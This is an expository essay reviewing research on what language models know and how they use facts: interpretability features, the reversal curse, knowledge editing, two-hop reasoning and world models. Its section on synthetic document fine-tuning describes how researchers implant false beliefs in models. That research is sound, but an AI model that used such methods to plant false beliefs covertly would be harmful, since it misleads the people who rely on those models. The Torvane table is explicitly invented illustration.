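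A state can be both sensitive and specific without having any effect. To test for a causal effect, Anthropic turned the feature up far beyond its normal maximum, which made Claude call itself the bridge and steer conversations on any topic back to it. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with this "Golden Gate Claude". The experiment shows that the feature can control the output. It reveals less about how much the feature contributes at ordinary strength, since the model would not normally reach such a value.

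It is harder to show that the model succeeds because it uses the feature. For instance, the feature should help the model answer "What's the orange bridge in SF called?" Turning the feature up made Claude's answers worse, so that experiment can't directly show that the feature helps. A better test would be to remove the feature and see whether the model fails on questions about this bridge but not on other questions. Beckmann and Queloz rely partly on the plausible but indirect argument that training will favour a feature that tells the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so helps to predict the next token.

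Finally, it must be possible for the feature to be wrong. If a photograph of a similar red bridge in Lisbon activated it strongly, most people would call this a mistake, but some standard has to make it one. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the model's use of the concept. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal instead to the feature's history. They argue that training selects internal states for their effects, roughly as evolution selects hearts for pumping blood, so a state can fail to do what training selected it to do. A sceptic could accept this and still object that training selected the feature for predicting text about the bridge, which is not obviously the same as tracking the bridge.

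### What a probe leaves open

Many studies stop at the first of these tests because finding information in a model is much easier than showing that the model uses it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models for the difference between events that are commonplace (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and nonsensical (using yesterday).

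Researchers gave language models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as an improbable one and an impossible one. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal state at the final full stop of one sentence from its state at the same point in the other. They then averaged the differences to get a direction that works as a simple probe. For a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's state by this direction and checked which result was higher.

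In models with at least two billion weights, the probe worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model gave the sentences. It could tell "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contains the same words. It could also tell research funded by a traveller, which is improbable, from research funded by a microscope, which makes no sense. Sentence probability was systematically misleading on pairs of this kind, presumably because microscopes and research often appear together.

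Lepori and colleagues could also use the probe's readings to predict what share of people would call an event possible. With Gemma-2-9B, the predictions for staying awake for five hours, five days and five years were 94, 67 and 25 per cent. The actual figures were 100, 53 and 5 per cent. Predictions based on sentence probability were close to 60 per cent for all three.

So the models contain information about which events are possible, but what the directions represent is less certain. The direction that separates impossible events from nonsensical ones correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence, so it may have as much to do with ease of picturing as with possibility. The probe's success also doesn't show that the models use these directions, because the researchers did the multiplication themselves.

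Lepori and colleagues recognised this and intervened on two of the smaller models by adding the directions, at five times their usual size, while the models completed sentence openings. After "Someone fixed the car with a", Gemma-2-2B normally suggested a hammer and a screwdriver. Its suggestions included a rubber band when they pushed it towards the improbable, and a smile when they pushed it towards the nonsensical. But when they pushed Llama-3.2-3B towards the nonsensical after "Someone hit the ball with a", it still suggested "bat" and "club".

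On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to text steered toward the impossible than to text steered toward the improbable, and the lowest probability to text steered toward the nonsensical. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared the steered text with unsteered text, but not with text steered equally strongly in a random direction, which might also have been strange. And even if a direction changes what a model writes, the model may not use it to evaluate a sentence written by someone else.

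### Following a chain of two facts

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reaches the answer, Austin, by two routes. One first identifies the state as Texas, and the other is a shortcut that skips this step. A model that had memorised a similar sentence would need only the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output.

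They first trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt they added the difference back in:

original output = contributions of the features + error

The graph shows the errors as separate nodes. These nodes make the totals correct, but nobody can interpret them, so they measure how much the graph leaves unexplained. The researchers also copied the attention patterns from the original model without explaining why attention went where it did. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

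Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that favour naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model relied only on the shortcut, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

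To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. Their method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes.

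In the preeclampsia case, the pregnancy and the other signs together activate the features for the disease. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, which gave better evidence that a model uses its features than the Golden Gate experiment did. The model had originally asked a good question, but with the features suppressed it asked about a symptom that made sense for a different disease.

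### One content for several tasks

A model might still have one representation of Texas for questions about capitals and another for questions about cowboys. For a fact to connect with many others, the same representation should serve many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They looked for a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, such that strengthening the direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later. To find these directions at a given layer, they calculated

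*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

*J* is a table of how much a small change to each number in the current list changes each number in the final list. The paper averages this table over a thousand prompts so that it reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say. Combining *J* with the model's usual way of scoring words gives one direction per word. The paper calls the set of states that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space.

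The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a "global workspace" they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space works similarly in some respects, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

To test whether different questions use the same representation of a country, the researchers took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and swapped the direction for France with the one for China. They made the same swap for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then extended the test to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled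 the strength of the swap.

Results were best for countries and poor for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's direction was only weakly present before the change. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form that doesn't match the words. These results are good evidence that some contents serve several tasks, but they don't show that most do.

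Exchanges also changed the hidden steps in chains of facts. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Nanda considers another explanation for such results. When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without ever identifying France. If so, exchanging the country and exchanging the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda reproduced the core findings on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B and thinks his alternative unlikely, although the two exchanges were comparably effective on some of his own prompts.

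The paper also gives a more precise reason to be cautious about probes, which is that most of what its probes detected had little effect on the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues made probes for the hidden steps in 90 prompts and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, yet exchanging it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space.

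A concept can be in the J-space even when the task doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was detectable in both cases, but only the question about authors depended on it.

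Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, think that using one representation in many calculations fits the theory's idea of global availability. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection of commentaries, do not find the case for a global workspace conclusive. Nanda sets aside the comparison with the brain but is convinced that models have some working memory for intermediate steps.

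Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing its ten strongest directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a multiple-choice exam barely changed. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answers to choose from, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but that may depend on how the question is asked.

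## Whether a newly learned fact can be used in other situations

To test whether a language model can use a fact in a new situation, researchers need a fact that was not in its training text, because otherwise that text may have included the situation too. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used made-up facts for this purpose, including one that a woman named Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*.

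Researchers can put a new fact in the prompt or teach it to the model by fine-tuning. If the fact is in the prompt, the tokens of the name and the title each have a residual stream, and attention can copy information from either. When the user asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*, an attention head can find the earlier mention of the title and copy the name from the same sentence.

After fine-tuning, the model has only changed weights, not a sentence to look back at, and those changes matter when the new text activates them. Meng and colleagues' edits, for example, respond to the pattern that the subject's name produces. A question containing "Daphne Barrington" would trigger such an edit, but a question that mentions only the title produces a different pattern and may barely trigger it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many more weights but has a similar problem.

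### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They added 30 paraphrases of each fact, always in the same order. They also included other facts in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such sentences can be reversed.

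When the question followed the trained order, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50.0 per cent of the time, though descriptions are harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.1 per cent or less, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Yet models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference.

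Something similar seems to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid answering questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

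The most likely cause is the training task. Predicting the next token of "Daphne Barrington is the director of" trains a model to produce the title from the name, but not the name from the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0 per cent, while GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

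Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because a few facts appear very often in any collection of text and most appear rarely. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to directly compare supplying facts in the prompt with supplying them through fine-tuning. With all of Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect on reversals. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had been the right answer during training.

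Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. They built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals of these facts, although still worse than when the facts were in its prompt. They suggest that the model could also use other facts to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings. That might be a use of connected knowledge, or it might only be an association between eagles, wings and birds.

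Their remedy was to have a model read the training facts in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then to add these inferences to the fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model often matched or outperformed one given the facts in its prompt. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a model can reverse a fact stored in its weights, because the reversing was done while the fact was in the prompt, before fine-tuning.

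### What should change when one fact changes

If a model believes that Prince had a brother called Nicholas Carminowe, it ought to change its mind about a few other things. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They built a test called RippleEdits from 5,000 edits, and used this invented brother to illustrate what it checks:

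- Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, should include Carminowe.
- The new fact should also hold for Prince under his full name.
- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods could usually change the fact itself but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any change to the weights. Later papers disagree about what is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst results on the two-step questions, such as the one about Paisley Park, whereas *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the most challenging as logical consequences, such as Carminowe having Prince as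 a brother.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. In one example, a model is edited so that James Watt is the creator of the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow, his employer, is in Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

After GPT-J was edited with Meng and colleagues' first method, it recalled 88.3 per cent of the edited facts. But it answered only 7.4 per cent of the chained questions, compared with 40.5 per cent of the original questions before the edits, even though a correct answer to any one of three phrasings earned the point. Meng and colleagues' later method raised recall to 96.2 per cent, but the model still answered only 7.0 per cent of the chained questions.

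The first method's score rose to 19.9 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning, a procedure known as chain of thought. This helps because the edit responds to a name. The question about *WALL-E* does not mention the University of Glasgow, but that name can activate the edit once the model has written it.

These results may reflect the editing methods as much as the models. Forcing a new answer into a few layers is unlike learning a fact from many texts, so models that learned their facts through ordinary training are also worth examining.

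### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models separate facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked two-step questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training text also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

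The models, which included GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B did better than chance if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Llama 3 8B can also sometimes combine a newly learned fact with a real one it already knew, but it usually doesn't. The researchers taught it, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, but correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-step questions. If it could always combine the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 64 per cent.

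The order of the layers is one proposed cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that layer 20 supplies "Hay" in response to "Russ", and layer 10 supplies "Showing" in response to "Hay". By the time layer 20 supplies "Hay", layer 10 has already run and can't use it. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have scored around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues then ensured the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and accuracy stayed near chance.

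Part of the difficulty may still be that the model needs a fact stored in a layer it has already passed. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times, which gives a lookup in an early layer another chance. With one training method, these models solved longer chains with every loop, reaching 25 steps at the tenth. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) complicates this explanation, because it finds that the answer to a later step can become readable in the model before the answer to an earlier one. The paper suggests that earlier words in the question can prompt the model to recall a later fact directly, without going through the chain of lookups.

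*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why writing helps. In a transformer with a single layer, let *N* be the number of things it knows about, *R* the number of relations between them, *k* the number of steps and *d* the length of the lists of numbers that represent the things. Leaving out constant factors, the required length is

without written steps: *d* ≈ *R*ᵏ log *N*

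with written steps: *d* ≈ *R* log *N* + *k*

With 10 relations and three steps, *R*ᵏ is 1,000 while *R* is 10. A very wide feed-forward layer can avoid this growth, and real models have many layers, so the formula doesn't set a limit for them. But it shows how quickly the resources needed to do everything at once can grow.

Balesni and colleagues suspect instead that the model's internal state for producing the word "Hay" may not be the state it needs for looking up a fact about her, since it learned the name as the answer to one question and the subject of another. This problem might not arise with Scala, because ordinary text often uses that word in both roles. That would explain why one real fact makes such a difference, though Balesni and colleagues found the difference surprising and left it for later work.

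More recent tests of larger models show higher scores but a similar gap. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with written reasoning switched off, on chains of real facts in which the model knew every fact. From memory, the models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more steps. When the facts were in the prompt, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, the models answered every two-step question correctly.

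Some of the success from memory may come from shortcuts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may not need to know the year if it has often seen her name near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which the database Wikidata directly links items that aren't neighbours in the chain, but non-neighbouring items in the remaining chains can still appear on the same page of training text.

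Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough either. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could nearly always name a direct neighbour, but they named a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models scored close to chance on a simple two-step question about birth years, even though the input contained the facts. The largest had 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens, far less than leading models. By contrast, *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably follow five or six steps without written reasoning. Following links seems to improve much with scale, but that doesn't show how well the best models do it with facts from memory.

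### A fact that no training text states

In all of these experiments, the new fact was stated explicitly. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left it out in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities, for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away from it. The model also learned about four other hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each.

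When asked to name the city, the model was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It also assigned 57 per cent probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. To do this it had to combine a new fact, the city's location, with what it had already learned, as in the Scala experiment.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as *x* + 14, and it could often write the formula. It could also find the input for a given output, though it had only seen examples that went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues think it avoided the reversal curse because it had learned to invert simple functions in earlier training, whereas no general rule leads from the title of a film to the name of an imaginary director.

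GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning on thousands of the examples than with up to 200 of them in its prompt. So the advantage of the prompt, which Lampinen and colleagues found for stated facts, doesn't extend to everything a model can learn. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the ability is unreliable. The model failed on some functions and was only slightly better than the baseline at composing two functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where they compared it with GPT-3.5.

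*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to hypotheses about the source of information. Models fine-tuned on both reliable and unreliable sources learn more from the reliable ones, and the paper suggests that they infer which sources are reliable from other facts in the training data.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases all restated one sentence, but people rarely learn an important fact that way. They come across it in conversations, instructions and news, often along with its consequences. Too little variety in the training text may therefore be another cause of poor transfer.

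In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that supplies this variety. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact, plus an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

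They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model often used the false temperature in these tasks, even though it had only read documents about it. The researchers found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases. Editing the weights directly worked poorly, even with a newer method than those of 2023.

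Stating the false fact in a persuasive prompt also affected the model's work on these tasks. But the prompted model often stopped asserting the fact when another model argued against it or the researchers told it to reason from first principles. The fine-tuned model usually kept asserting the fact unless it was absurd. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

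These tests measure how firmly a model holds a fact, which isn't the same as how well it understands it. A model that abandons the inverse cube law after thinking about planets has arguably used its knowledge better than one that defends it. Some of the bakery questions also weren't entirely new, because Slocum and colleagues wrote a background story for each fact that included some of its consequences, and the training documents drew on that story. The smart-oven task is better evidence because writing code is very different from reading those documents.

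To see whether the model represented the false facts as true, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, including implanted ones. The probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They caution that it might have detected something odd about the synthetic documents rather than the model's disbelief.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the effects of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt for a fact the model had never seen. On simple questions, the original model treated the fact as ordinary knowledge in 9 per cent of answers, compared with 65 per cent after training on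 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

In calculating the 9 per cent, Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the prompt as its source, and the original model nearly always did so when it used the fact. So training changed how the model treated the fact more than whether it could use it. When the user pushed back, the new model still abandoned its facts more easily than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

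### Twelve questions about a glue

Suppose researchers test a single fact by fine-tuning a model on many paraphrases of the statement that vinegar dissolves Torvane, a glue that doesn't exist. They then ask the model twelve questions, two of each of six kinds, 100 times each, without letting it write out its reasoning. They put the same questions to a second copy of the model, fine-tuned instead on an equal amount of unrelated text. The scores below are made up and show the percentage of correct answers.

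| Kind | Question and correct answer | Never taught | Taught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What does vinegar do to Torvane? (Dissolves it) | 10 | 96 | +86 |
| Paraphrase | Can Torvane withstand vinegar? (No) | 50 | 94 | +44 |
| Reversal | Which brand of glue dissolves in vinegar? (Torvane) | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Reversal | Is the glue that dissolves in vinegar Torvane or Keltrin? (Torvane) | 50 | 53 | +3 |
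| Two-step | Would a Torvane seal last in a jar of pickled gherkins? (No) | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| Two-step | Would Torvane survive in the sour liquid that wine turns into? (No) | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Advice | How can I get dried Torvane off a table? (With vinegar) | 35 | 75 | +40 |
| Advice | I mended a salad bowl with Torvane. What should I keep out of it? (Vinegar) | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Counterfactual | If Torvane resisted vinegar, would it hold in a jar of gherkins? (Yes) | 85 | 60 | −25 |
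| Counterfactual | If nobody could buy vinegar, would Torvane be harder to remove? (Yes) | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| Control | Does vinegar dissolve glass? (No) | 97 | 96 | −1 |
| Control | What sort of glue suits balsa wood? (Wood glue, for example) | 93 | 91 | −2 |

The taught model averages 66 per cent and the untaught model 46, so learning the fact adds about 20 points. The untaught model gets some answers right because it can guess the yes-or-no questions and suggests vinegar for removing all sorts of glue. More than half of the 20-point gain comes from the two paraphrases, and the gains on the reversals are too small to tell from chance with 100 attempts.

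On the first counterfactual, the taught model does worse than the untaught one, as if it had learned to connect Torvane with failure in vinegar and still relied on that connection when the question required setting it aside. The average change across the two counterfactuals is zero, so looking only at the average for each kind of question would hide this problem.

Whether the model passes also depends on the mix of questions. With a passing grade of 0.7, it would fail by Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard, but without the two reversal questions its average would be 74 per cent. It would be sensible to add a third run in which the untaught model is given the fact in its prompt. If that model answered the reversal questions correctly, the questions would be fair, and the failure would be due to how fine-tuning had taught the fact.

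### Two readings of partial transfer

Someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees could say that the taught model understands its fact a little. It gives useful advice that no training sentence contained, and it can sometimes connect the fact with what it knew before. People's knowledge is uneven too. A student who has learned French words from a list may know that "vinaigre" means vinegar but struggle to recall the French word. Few people would conclude that she had learned nothing about what it means. Many philosophers would add that there is little to understand in a single fact about a glue.

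The other reading is that the model has learned which words tend to follow which. This explains why it scores well when the question follows the order of the training text and badly when it doesn't. It also explains why Balesni and colleagues' model could combine facts from a shared document, since the first name in such a document can help predict the last one directly. The student can usually recognise the right French word when she sees it, but GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

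The City 50337 experiment is harder to explain this way. No training document connected the city with Paris or with French food, so the model had to use the distances to identify the city as a place it already knew about. A defender of the second reading could say that this is still association, between numbers and places. But the more the model can infer from such associations, the less the two readings differ.

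A better test would teach the Torvane fact through thousands of varied documents that never mention vinegar before the glue, never state a consequence, and never mention pickles, salad or table tops. The results would favour a graded form of understanding if the scores for two-step questions and advice rose with the variety of the documents, and the model stopped getting the first counterfactual wrong. They would favour association if the scores rose only when the documents contained the answers or some of the words in the questions.

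Researchers could also look for a single internal state that represents dissolving in vinegar and weaken it while the model answers each question. If the gains on the paraphrases, the advice and the two-step questions all disappeared, the model would be using one piece of knowledge for several purposes. If only the gains on the paraphrases disappeared, it would have learned separate responses that happen to agree.

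## The argument that predicting the next token requires a model of the world

GPT-3.5 identified City 50337 as Paris from distances alone, presumably because this made other distances easier to predict. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had made the general form of this argument in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality."

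He gave a fuller version to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and claims that a network that compresses text really well learns some representation of the process behind it. Sutskever was speaking off the cuff, but his argument comes to roughly this:

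1. The world, including the people in it, produces text.
2. Regularities in text therefore reflect regularities in the world.
3. Training a model to predict the next token makes it compress those regularities.
4. The best compression of them represents whatever produced them.
5. So a model that predicts text well enough contains a model of the world.

His example is a model that has to predict the murderer's name when the detective announces it on the last page of a novel. Word counts help very little, because every suspect's name appears often in the book. The clues help much more, but only if the model has kept track of who was where and who wanted what. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of a physics professor who thinks in silence before answering a student. The transcript contains only the answer, so to predict it, a model must somehow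 compensate for the missing thought.

Sutskever also thinks that accuracy and understanding rise together. He mentions an early OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable.

### What counts as a world model

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed in a 2024 essay grading models of the world by the questions they can help answer. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains his scale using the solar system. At the bottom is a look-up table, like the table program's list of which solids float. A map of the planets shows which one is closest to the Sun, but not where Earth will be tomorrow. Predicting that requires something like an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets that a user can run forward. A simulator that calculates with gravity can also show how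 Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier, which an orrery can't.

Sutskever's detective story requires at least an orrery, because people in the story move about and learn things. Mitchell thought most of the evidence from language models was for maps, and some was for orrery-like tracking of characters in a story. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators.

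*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines the term more formally: a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal state into a simplified copy of the process that generates its data. The copy must preserve how the parts of that process relate. In Andreas's terms, this defines a map. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a world model usually means something that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, so it runs forward by definition.

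Companies also use the phrase for products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) applies it to systems that generate video of a scene and to systems that calculate a scene's geometry and physics. Sutskever's claim is about something that forms inside a language model without anyone designing it. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Language Models as World Models?*, Andreas treats part of the debate as a question of terminology but regards the most important questions as empirical.

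### What the training loss rewards

Let *p* be the true probabilities of the tokens that could come next in a given text, and *q* the probabilities that the model gives them. The expected penalty, or loss, is

expected loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

*H*(*p*) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. KL(*p*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Training can't change *H*(*p*), so it can lower the loss only by moving *q* closer to *p*.

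With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can store the text in about as many bits as the total loss, which is why Sutskever treats prediction and compression as the same thing.

In a simple thought experiment, a walker is in a row of three rooms. Once a minute he moves left or right, and a clerk writes down L or R. At either end only one move is possible, and in the middle both are equally likely. The model gets a long string of these letters and no information about the rooms.

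Half of all moves start in the middle, where two next letters are equally likely and the average loss is 1 bit. The other half start at an end, where the next letter is certain and the loss can be zero. A predictor that always identifies the right room can therefore average 0.5 bits per move. This is the entropy per move, so no predictor can do better on average.

A predictor that ignores context gives L and R a half each, since they are equally common, and pays 1 bit per move. Looking at the last letter helps. After an L, the walker has either just reached the left room or just come back to the middle from the right, and the two are equally likely. The next letter is certain to be R in one case and has an even chance in the other, so R has a probability of ¾. The average cost is

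−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

The extra 0.31 bits are the KL term. To eliminate them, the predictor must work out which room the walker is in. No letter names the room, but the predictor can infer it from the sequence. The walker can make two L moves in a row only by going from the right room to the left one, so once LL has appeared, the predictor can place him in the left room and update his position after every letter.

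A table of past moves gets most of the same benefit without tracking anything:

| What the predictor uses | Bits per move | Lines in the table |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.00 | 1 |
| Last move | 0.81 | 2 |
| Last 2 moves | 0.69 | 4 |
| Last 5 moves | 0.58 | 14 |
| Last 10 moves | 0.51 | 94 |
| Last 20 moves | 0.5004 | 3,070 |
| The room | 0.50 | 3 |

The table does worse only when all the moves it covers alternate, as in LRLRLR, because the room can't be worked out without an LL or RR. When the table covers ten moves, this happens about 5 per cent of the time.

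### What good prediction leaves open

The table is a problem for Sutskever's claim that better prediction brings a more faithful picture of the world. A predictor can cut its loss from 1 bit to 0.51 bits just by using a longer table, and someone who sees only the loss can't tell this table from a room-tracker that makes occasional mistakes. If a builder added a fourth room on the right, the difference would show. The room-tracker would need a new room and a new rule for the old end room, but many of the table's lines would be wrong because RR would no longer mean that the walker had reached the end.

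Prediction also differs from compression. In Freeborn's inequality, a good compression keeps the combined length of the hypothesis and the remaining data short. The training loss measures only the length of the remaining data, not the size of the predictor. But a network has a limited number of weights, and the number of possible histories roughly doubles with every two extra moves. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, no model could store a table of all the texts it might be given. It has to generalise in some way, though this needn't involve anything as neat as three rooms.

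Even perfect predictors can work differently. One could store the last letter and whether the number of moves since the last LL or RR is even or odd. If the number is even, it predicts the opposite of the last letter, and if it is odd, it gives each letter a probability of one half. This program reaches 0.5 bits, and nothing in it is labelled as a room. But anyone who reads both stored items can work out the room, so the program might well count as having a model of the rooms by the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* That depends on how simple the definition requires the function from the stored items to the room to be.

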